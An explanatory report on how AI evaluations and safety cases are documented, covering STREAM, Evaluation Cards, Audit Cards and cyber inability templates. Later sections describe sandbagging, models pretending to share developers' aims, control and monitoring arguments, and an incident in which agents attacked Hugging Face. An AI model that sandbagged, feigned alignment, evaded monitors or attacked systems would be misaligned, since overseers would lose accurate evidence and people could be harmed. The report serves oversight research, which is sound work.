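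Batzner and colleagues tested how useful these files are by rerunning three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing the scores question by question. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun followed the same recipe but used different questions, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Average scores would have shown that the results differed, but not why. Even the detailed files were not always enough to identify the cause when information about how the model had been run was missing.

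### Partial records and new versions

Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records mainly because most of its results already existed. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and about 71% of its test runs came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Someone who copies a score from a paper cannot recover a temperature setting that the paper didn't report. If the format required one, the score would be left out unless someone paid to run the test again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the tests would cost about $221,000 at mid-range model prices and $368,000 at higher ones. Both figures are rough, since they are based on 1,000 short questions per benchmark and exclude expensive items such as agent runs.

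This openness leaves many fields empty. On average across the repository's 31 source formats, contributors gave the model's name in 100% of cases and an identifier for the metric in 77%, but the temperature in only 23%. The hosting service is missing or "unknown" in 98% of all results, counted individually rather than averaged by format.

New versions of the format can add fields as the technology changes, such as fields for reasoning models or agent runs, and older records remain valid under the version in force when contributors submitted them. Adding a field is therefore much easier than it is for the EU form. Nobody edits a record once the repository has accepted it. Contributors correct an error by adding a new record linked to the old one. Mistaken records stay in place with a retraction notice, so researchers can still check earlier analyses.

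The maintainers do not choose between conflicting results from valid methods. Both LLaMA scores would stay in the repository, each listed with the harness used to produce it. This is the right policy for an archive, but it leaves readers to decide which scores they can compare.

### How Evaluation Cards interprets the records

*Evaluation Cards* is meant to help with that decision. It comes from some of the same researchers as Every Eval Ever, and combines that project's records with information about models and automatically written descriptions of benchmarks. It also tries to match different names for the same thing. This is needed because Every Eval Ever's list of its most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

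Two scores labelled "MATH" may come from different questions, so every result gets a place in a hierarchy of up to five levels. The family groups related benchmarks, and the composite is a collection published under one heading. Below these come the benchmark itself, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions) and the metric. For example, a GPT-5 score on "MATH" is recorded under the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis composite, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced-math split and the accuracy metric.

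The tool then computes four signals:

| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for repeating the test are available | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry | Measures documentation, not the quality of the test |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and which risks the benchmark carries | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
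| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or reporters differ by more than 5% | Uses the same threshold for every benchmark and ignores chance variation |

The single threshold is a problem for short tests. On a 30-question benchmark, two more correct answers raise the score by almost seven points, so two runs of the same model can differ that much by chance.

The LLaMA example shows why more than one signal is necessary. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, the reproducibility signal checks only the temperature and the maximum output length. If both LLaMA records had included those settings, they would have passed even without naming a harness. The comparability signal would have flagged the 14.9-point gap, which is far above the threshold, but it works only when someone else has reported a score for the same model and benchmark.

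Readers can view the signals in a research mode that lists the missing fields or in a summary mode written for policymakers. In the summary, they might read that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. The two modes serve both audiences without requiring developers to write a second report.

### What the audit found

*Evaluation Cards* applied the signals to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic reproducibility field was missing in 96.5% of cases, where a case is one model's result on one metric of one benchmark. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and limits of the run were missing from every agent test. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and ten interviews with evaluators and policy staff, while the body gives 101,955 and twelve, but the difference in the number of results is too small to affect the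 findings.

On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives a lower figure, with 78% of results leaving out at least one setup item. The site counts 134,652 cases, against 50,461 in the paper, so the improvement may come from the new results rather than from better reporting. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide describes the tool as still in beta.

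Independent checks were rare, as only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where the researchers could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric, 51.9% of the groups differed by more than the 5% threshold. That is alarming, but it comes from only 181 groups. Among the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% showed such a difference, though most of those pairs presumably had no directly comparable scores.

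Some of the disagreements may also come from faulty matching. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks, and according to the paper, confusing two benchmarks can create false disagreements. One of the paper's examples also looks doubtful, because the two results may come from different models. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and another organisation reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models that range from about one billion to 90 billion parameters.

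For the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, developers filled in an average of 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields and outside parties 16.6%. This fits the complaint that companies publish scores as advertising. The audit covers only information that reached the repository, so it may have missed settings, such as temperature, that a developer disclosed on page 140 of a model report. Even so, a reader comparing models would have trouble finding them there.

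The median completeness score of 10.7% needs the most caution. Of the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with an automatically written description score 93% and the others 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have such a description. The median therefore mostly reflects how few descriptions the software has produced so far, and a benchmark with a low score may still have a good paper describing it.

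### EvalCards, a different proposal

The similarly named EvalCards is a short summary that a developer would publish for each model. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, derived it from a review of 68 papers. It covers the input types and languages tested, capability and safety results, and outside risk assessments. One abstract of *EvalCards* gives the full name as "Evaluation Disclosure Cards". Dhar also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, but that tool gathers results from many sources and doesn't depend on developers to write anything.

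Dhar and colleagues used public documents to fill in their card for three models and had to enter "N.A" repeatedly. They found no outside risk assessment for any of them, and no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0. For OLMo 2, they found one average score over six safety datasets, which could hide a poor result on any one of them. Google's documentation listed the languages in which Gemini was "trained to work", but didn't show that anyone had tested the model in those languages.

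The exercise also exposed a flaw in the card. It has one column for scores from zero-shot prompting, in which the model sees no worked examples, and another for "alternative prompting". When Dhar and colleagues could not tell which method a developer had used, they put the score in the "alternative" column. Readers who see only the card could wrongly conclude that the developer used alternative prompting. Critics of standard formats warn about this kind of false precision, but here a column for unknown methods would solve the problem.

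### Permissive or mandatory fields

*Evaluation Cards* deliberately accepts incomplete records, arguing that forms evaluators must complete by hand have not caught on and that a partly filled record is still useful. It gives no grades and relies instead on making gaps visible. The EvalEval Coalition tells developers that the fastest way to improve their page is to report more, and its checklist for new models includes the harness and its version, the settings, and the exact split and metric.

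Accepting incomplete records has clearly helped the repositories grow, but nobody yet knows whether developers fill in gaps because others can see them. The project lists tracking completeness over time as future work. A developer has an obvious reason to withhold a setting if disclosing it would show that an impressive score came from an unusually generous test.

Mandatory fields would remove that option, but only if the person completing the record knows the answers. Every Eval Ever already requires contributors to identify the harness, yet one HELM record in the repository gives the version as "unknown". Requiring the same fields from everyone would mostly produce more such entries or drive away the people who copy old results.

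It would be better to base the duty to disclose on who ran the test. A developer that reports its own results has the harness, the settings and the exact questions, so it should have to disclose them or give a reason. Some hosted services do not let users set a temperature, and "not adjustable" would be an acceptable reason. Someone copying a score from an old paper could leave the same fields blank. The source block already separates these cases, so this change needs only a conditional field like those in the EU form.

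Neither objection to templates is very strong when the list is this short. A rival would learn little about how a company trained its model from the harness and the temperature, although detailed prompts and scaffolds may be more useful to it. Small firms that use common software would also have little work to do, because Batzner and colleagues provide programs that automatically convert logs from HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI. A firm with its own testing software would have to write a converter.

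The objection that systems differ applies more strongly to the format as a whole. Every Eval Ever works best for tests of a single model on text, and only partly covers images, human preference ratings and groups of agents. *Evaluation Cards* supports only language models. The image generator and the protein model from the previous section would need modules that do not yet exist.

### What a common record cannot fix

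A complete record can describe a bad test. Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure medical skill but consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Two laboratories could disclose every setting and obtain identical scores, but a hospital would still not know whether the model could take a patient's history. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, and that it cannot fully prevent this.

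Contamination is a related problem. If a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, a high score may show memory more than ability. *Evaluation Cards* allows for this only in free text about a benchmark's limitations, and that text does not count towards completeness. The designers want to add a dedicated field, but a developer would still have to search its training data and report honestly what it found.

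The records also leave out unpublished tests. A company that runs ten benchmarks and reports its six best results can fill in every field for those six, and readers won't know about the other four. The temperature and output length don't show how hard the testers tried to get the best performance out of a model. That effort matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. STREAM has a separate list of details to report for those tests.

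## Reporting tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks. When they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they hope for a low score, because it lets them release the model with lighter safeguards. But a model can score low because it doesn't know the answers, because the testers prompted it badly, or because its safety training led it to refuse questions it could have answered. An attacker with time and skill might find better prompts or get around the refusals.

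A claim such as "this model does not materially help build a biological weapon" means something different for a student than for a trained virologist, so readers need to know which user the developer has in mind. They also need to know which step towards a weapon the test represents, which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get good answers, and how well people do on the same questions. The developer should also state what result would have changed its conclusion, since otherwise any score could support the same claim.

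### The six parts of STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned these needs into 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting the fuller one.

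| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and misuse it has in mind; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, source of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools and computing limits |
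| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how people took the test, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion; evidence that would have overturned it; forecast; time for review; disagreements |

A test does not normally have to meet all 28 criteria. At most 23 apply, because a benchmark is graded either by people or automatically, and the developer either compares the model with people or explains why it did not. Three fewer apply to a multiple-choice test, because grading it requires no judgement.

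In the paper's invented example of how the threat criteria work, a developer worries about a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and tests whether the model can solve problems in laboratory work. The developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has that skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

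More criteria cover grading than any other topic because grading can distort a score without anyone noticing. For instance, automated graders tend to give higher scores to models from their own family, so the developer has to state whether it checked the grader against human experts or another program. The performance criteria allow for the best score as well as the average, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

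Human baselines can also mislead. Experts who are badly paid or short of time set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A smaller developer that can't afford a human study may instead show that a leading model scores higher than its own. This is a sensible concession to small firms, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that it could have a ratchet effect, because as the leading models improve, a model can become dangerous while still scoring below them.

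The interpretation criteria cover how the developer got from scores to a decision. A safety case would set out this reasoning as a full argument. The criteria include how long safety staff had to consider the results, because some companies have allowed only hours or days before a release.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could write ten poor questions, have one unqualified person score the answers, and still earn a high grade by disclosing all of it. As McCaslin and colleagues stress, a high grade is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. Grading only the reporting also makes the standard easy to comply with, because a developer that didn't test the model under alternative conditions gets full credit on that criterion for saying so and explaining why.

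### Good and poor entries

The hardest entry to write concerns elicitation, because outsiders can't see how much effort went into a test. A poor entry might read:

> We fine-tuned the model and used advanced prompting to bring out its full capabilities.

A good one, adapted from the paper's model text, might read:

> We tested a version without refusal training. It could search the web and a database of medical papers, and had two minutes and 16,384 tokens for each answer. It answered every question five times at a temperature of 1, and we counted the best answer. Six researchers spent eight weeks improving the prompts, which are in the annex. We did no further fine-tuning.

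Only the second entry gives a virologist or a statistician anything to check. The virologist could object that the model had no protein-design software, and the statistician could object that the testers picked the best of five answers using the answer key, which an attacker would not have.

Elicitation can also change the conclusion. In another of the paper's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better scaffolding. When it also gets more time and the best of its five answers is counted, it scores 63.7%. By the 60% threshold from the laboratory example, the first two scores would rule out expert skill, but the third would not. A developer could therefore report only the first score, accurately, and make the model seem less capable than the third score suggests.

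Developers also find it hard to state what would have proved them wrong. "Higher scores would have led us to reconsider" is a poor entry because it commits the developer to nothing. In McCaslin and colleagues' example entry, the developer sends government institutes a list of five conditions before testing and states that meeting three of them would raise the model's risk level. One condition is that the model beats the experts' average on at least two benchmarks. Another is that access to the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

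### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed.

For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and all three authors then settled disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for comment. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other readers could grade the reports differently.

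They also chose companies that already disclosed a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) recorded more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best grade earned by any test in the three reports. By that measure, eight of 23 criteria were fully met, eight were only partly met, and seven were not met at all. The total is 23 instead of 28, presumably because of the alternative criteria for graders and baselines.

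These totals combine the best of three companies' work, and individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench, its best result | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best result, on two tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

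The denominators differ because different criteria apply to each test. Both o3's ProtocolQA entry and Claude's LAB-Bench entry met 11 criteria, but the ProtocolQA result is better because fewer criteria applied to it. The gap between the two o3 tests is more informative because the same company described both in the same document. Secrecy and the lack of a checklist may each explain part of that gap.

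Some omissions clearly had nothing to do with secrecy. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Human scores for Google's tests were available in published papers. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

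The seven unmet criteria included sample questions, detailed elicitation and the conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

### One virology test in two formats

OpenAI gave o3 an early version of the virology test, which poses practical laboratory problems. The model had to choose one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that OpenAI's models had not improved at this kind of work.

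SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may no longer have been hard enough to separate good models from better ones. The final test also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

OpenAI's report disclosed that the test was single-answer multiple choice, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI would therefore have filled in a template's answer-format field correctly, but most readers would still have missed why the format mattered. STREAM goes further by requiring developers to flag scoring details that could affect how readers interpret a result. OpenAI did this well for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

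In a 2026 report on pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, SecureBio gives a virology score of 52.0%, higher than that of any other model it had tested. The fairer comparison is with o3's 44%. o3's old score of 59% could mislead readers again by making the new result look like a decline.

### Model reports in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 model report, so it is hard to say how much reporting has improved. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

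The GPT-5.5 assessment supports that impression, although it comes from an outside tester. SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio reports the model version, the number of runs per benchmark, how often the model refused, and how its scores compare with human experts' scores, all of which STREAM requires. But the assessment's sections on test results contain no sample questions and no scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

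Its uncertainty figures satisfy the standard but don't help the reader much. The virology score has a margin of ±0.3 percentage points over at least ten runs, which is so small that it probably reflects only the variation between runs. The test has 322 questions, and the choice of questions alone could add a standard error of almost three points. STREAM lets testers choose their measure of uncertainty, so readers need to check what the reported margin includes.

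Outside work of this kind counts towards a developer's STREAM grade only if the developer includes the details in its own model report. This rule spares readers from piecing a safety claim together from several documents, though it may seem harsh when the information is easy to find.

Some tests have been used long enough to allow comparisons over time. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, still lists the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. But developers' claims about their models have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A threshold for ruling out a capability is of little use once a developer assumes that its model has it. Readers then need to know whether the safeguards work, which makes STREAM's criterion on attempts to bypass them much more important.

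Public bodies have meanwhile been working on how to run the tests. The American standards agency NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks. NIST (2026) also describes a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in an international network that includes its AI centre. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes guidance on elicitation experiments. Common methods would shorten reports, because a developer could name the method and describe only any departures from it. Under STREAM, a developer testing an agent already needs only to name the scaffold if it is open-source.

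### Beyond biology benchmarks

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to other subjects, such as cybersecurity, would be fairly easy. Readers of any test report need to know the model version, the safeguards, the elicitation methods, the point of comparison and the result that would have changed the conclusion, so the criteria covering these could form a common core. The criteria on test construction and grading depend much more on the kind of test.

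In a cyber test, the model largely works in a computer environment instead of answering a list of questions. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute summarised one developer's cyber reporting, which covered 23 private challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The developer also described the model's working environment, which included a terminal, a code editor and standard tools for attacking computers. A reader would want to know how well the machines were defended, because breaking into a poorly defended network is weaker evidence of the model's ability. Grading is often easier than in biology, since a program can check whether the model reached its target.

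With agents, it can be unclear what counts as a refusal. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on nine tasks from a protein-design workflow with potential for misuse. On one task, the model refused in every run but still earned points because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the task's requirements. The score therefore depends on whether testers count a refusal as zero, leave it out, or grade whatever follows it. STREAM requires developers to disclose the effect of refusals where relevant, but an agent module should also specify how to score them.

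Leaving refusals out of test scores can distort comparisons between models. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. The few questions it answered may have been unusually easy, so its higher score is weak evidence that it has more knowledge of the subject.

Customers may also build their own scaffold for an agent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* focuses on the version that lets them do this and treats the result as an upper bound for the company's other products. This is a reasonable way to cover several products with one set of tests only if Meta's scaffolds were about as good as those its customers could build. Readers need the elicitation details to judge whether they were.

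Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely for dangerous behaviour, has no fixed questions or answer key, so a confidence interval would make little sense. The nearest equivalent is a description of the testers' expertise, instructions and hours. SecureBio reports that three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with the GPT-5.5 versions. It also states that it did not systematically test how well the safeguards resist attack, so readers know not to treat the sessions as a security test.

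Studies with human participants need the most new fields. They measure "uplift", the extent to which people perform a task better with a model than without one. Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues described many ways in which such a study can go wrong:

- Participants in the group without AI may use a chatbot at home, or come across AI answers in an ordinary search engine.
- Participants with AI may not know how to use it well, for instance because they don't realise they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment.
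- A company may recruit its own employees, who have more technical skill than many attackers.
- One person may contaminate shared laboratory equipment and ruin another's work.
- Safety may require a harmless substitute for the real pathogen, which may not present the same difficulties.

A reader needs to know how the researchers dealt with each of these. STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on such studies and points to clinical trial reporting rules as a model.

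Reports on open-weight models need longer forecasts more than they need different tests. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards or train it further, and the developer can't recall it. Results with the safeguards switched on are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. STREAM requires developers of open-weight models to forecast how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months, compared with three to six months for other developers. These forecasts will often be wrong, but they show whether the developer has considered what other people might do with its model.

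### Who tested the model, and with what access

STREAM concentrates on the test itself, but readers also have reason to ask who ran it. A company that tests its own model benefits from a reassuring result, and an outside tester may depend on the company for access and money.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for this context, which developers can add to a model report or publish separately. It covers who ran the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, a card would record the week of access, the disabled filters, how OpenAI selected and paid SecureBio, and whether anyone independent checked the findings.

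Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part of the card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for their methods, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only three reports included any information on integrity, and it tended to concern the people who provided human baselines rather than the testers. No report specified when its findings would become outdated, for instance if the model was trained further.

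These scores, like STREAM's, measure disclosure, not quality. A tester who admits that nobody reviewed the work and explains why gets full marks for review. The three-point scale is crude and the reports are now old, but the gap between the scores for the parts on method and those on integrity is too large to be an accident of scoring.

The rules in force at the time did little to close this gap. Of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two about access and resources. A developer could follow most of them without revealing that an outside tester had only a few days and could see only the finished product.

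### Hazardous details and attestation

Publishing details about these tests carries risks. A sample question may contain a useful step towards a weapon, and a list of successful jailbreaks shows attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. Published questions can contaminate a test by ending up in later models' training data. Some elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable.

These are good reasons to withhold certain details, but they apply to only a few of the 28 criteria. An attacker gains nothing from the number of runs, the graders' qualifications or the time staff had to review the results. Even a heavily redacted sample question can still be informative. McCaslin and colleagues' example blacks out the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see that the question calls for a long technical protocol and is of average difficulty. Releasing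 one question also contaminates a test much less than releasing all of them.

For details that must stay secret, STREAM relies on attestation. The developer gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the model report. A developer that does this loses no points for the omission. The rule is looser for methods of bypassing safeguards. The developer may leave out hazardous details after sharing them with a third party, and STREAM does not explicitly require a statement from that party. It should require one, because otherwise readers learn only that a third party received the information.

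The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. "An institute has reviewed our elicitation methods" is little better than the developer's own assurance. An attestation would be far more useful if the institute stated that it had read every prompt, repeated the test on 50 questions, and failed to raise the score in two weeks of trying. The institute should also state what it could not check.

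An attestation therefore needs its own short audit card that describes the institute's expertise, access and independence. Independence is the hardest to secure. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that developers give outside testers access voluntarily, so an institute that publishes an unwelcome statement might lose access to the next model.

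## Templates for safety cases and risk reports

A STREAM entry can supply evidence for a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. Because a safety case is an argument, a template for one can specify only which kinds of statement the developer must make and which links between them it must defend. It cannot prescribe units or ranges for the answers the way the EU's documentation form does.

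### Claims, arguments and evidence

Several of the templates for AI use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model does not help amateurs attack power grids". Evidence is material a reader can check, such as the log of a test. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The developer starts with a broad claim and replaces it with narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly.

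*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so the claim that cyber risk is acceptable becomes a set of claims that the risk from each kind of attack is acceptable. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a testable one. For example, "the model is bad at finding weaknesses in software" becomes "the model failed this set of tasks".

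Decomposition assumes that the list of parts is complete, and substitution assumes that the tasks resemble the real activity. The developer writes down each assumption as a separate side-claim and also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a link might not hold.

Two developers can use the same template but choose different attackers, tests and pass marks. Their documents will still list their assumptions in the same places, so critics can find them.

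### The cyber inability template, step by step

An inability argument is the claim that a model could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this type of argument because it is the simplest one for safety, and they chose cyberattacks because researchers already understood those risks fairly well.

The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' template is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. A full safety case would include similar claims about weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues state the limit in words because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a frontier model stays below a numerical limit. They also assume that someone else has already weighed the model's benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could therefore make the same top claim while tolerating very different amounts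 of risk.

The developer then splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. It cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it relies on monitoring for novel attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This branch could fail if an attack does its damage before anyone notices, or if the developer is unwilling to shut down a profitable product. If the model's weights are open, the developer cannot withdraw it.

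Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template's claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. The gap matters because the three items of evidence show that the developer is ready to react to a new kind of attack, but they don't show that the model won't enable one.

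For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. The developer must cover at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is less reliable for AI models than for people, because AI models sometimes fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones. The developer may also miss an easier attack because governments keep some methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

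Next, the developer turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which stand in for a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the AI model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether it can find weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them. Ideally, the developer sets the pass marks by measuring how people at each skill level perform with only internet search to help them.

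Several things can go wrong here. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers, which would distort the pass mark. Scores for separate skills may not show what a model can do when it combines them.

The developer also has to choose the test settings. The model can work alone, work with hints from a tester, or assist a person through a chat window. An attacker with some programming skill could build an agent from the model and achieve more than by chatting with it, so testing only the chat version could miss a serious risk. Experts can help justify the choice of settings, but nobody can prove that it covers every way of using the model.

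A test result can directly support the claim at the bottom of the structure, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentices at finding weaknesses. An independent review can check for mistakes in the testing. The developer must then show that the low score reflects low ability. The score may instead be low because the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly or because the model deliberately underperformed, which is called "sandbagging".

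To rule out poor elicitation, the developer documents its prompts, tools and extra training, and keeps improving them until further effort brings little gain. To rule out sandbagging, it trains the model further on the tasks, since this would probably cause a sudden jump in capability if the model had been hiding its ability. Neither answer is complete, because a hostile state may train on a private collection of software flaws, and other groups may keep their best methods secret. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend a cautious pass mark, so that a somewhat better result outside the laboratory would still not be dangerous.

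In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that current models could sandbag. Developers now take the possibility more seriously. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic checked for sandbagging during a 24-hour review before it began using Claude Mythos Preview internally.

The template treats each claim as true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. That would help because doubts about individual claims accumulate. Suppose a safety case depends on six steps and a reader is 90% confident in each. If the steps can fail independently, the reader should be only about 53% confident that the whole argument holds. The model might still be safe for other reasons, but the safety case would be much weaker than any single step.

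### When a model passes the dangerous tests

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability in its own risk framework. An inability argument does not work for such a model. The developer could still choose an attacker, select the tasks and run the tests, but the argument's lowest-level claim would be false, leaving the claims above it unsupported.

If the safety case failed, the developer would need a different argument for releasing the model, but releasing it could still be safe. The failure would also reveal little about the size of the danger. The template starts with the easiest attacks, so a high score shows that the model has passed the lowest threshold, but not by how much.

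Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives. A control argument accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but claims that safeguards prevent its use. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model will consistently behave well even when it could do harm. OpenAI combines elements of both. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company relies on monitoring, alignment (making harmful or unauthorised actions less likely) and security measures that limit what a system can access.

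The evidence has to change with the argument. For an inability argument, testers remove the safeguards and try to get the model to perform as well as it can. For a control argument, they attack the safeguards. A developer that relies on containment has to show what the model can reach and how hard people have tried to get past the barriers. One that relies on monitoring has to show that the monitors detect dangerous behaviour and that someone can intervene in time to prevent harm.

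Developers usually combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, others should prevent or limit the harm. An incident in July 2026, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, also led the company to conclude that sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems, is not enough on its own. An argument from layers depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If a single weakness lets a model past two layers, the developer has only one layer of protection. A template for such cases should therefore include a side-claim about independence, as the inability template does about the choice of tasks.

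The four invented systems earlier in this report needed different questions because they were different kinds of system. Astra is much the same kind of system as earlier chat models. A developer could give almost identical answers about the inputs, outputs and intended uses of a chat model and its successor, and still need a different safety template for each because only one of them fails the cyber tests. Which models a template can cover therefore depends on their capability as well as their type.

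Delaney and colleagues expect this problem to grow. They sort the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to inability, trustworthiness and control. Arguments from a lack of means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. Arguments from a lack of opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its controls against attack. Motive will probably matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developer's aims. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving evidence on all three, so that the safety case does not depend on any one part.

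Developers of open-weight models have fewer options because they cannot monitor or contain a model that other people run and retrain. Once such a model passes the cyber tests, its developer may have no other convincing template to use.

### Reusable parts for different systems

Writing a new template for every hazard and capability level would take a long time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a set of parts that developers can combine. The parts come from a review of 112 studies of safety cases and similar arguments.

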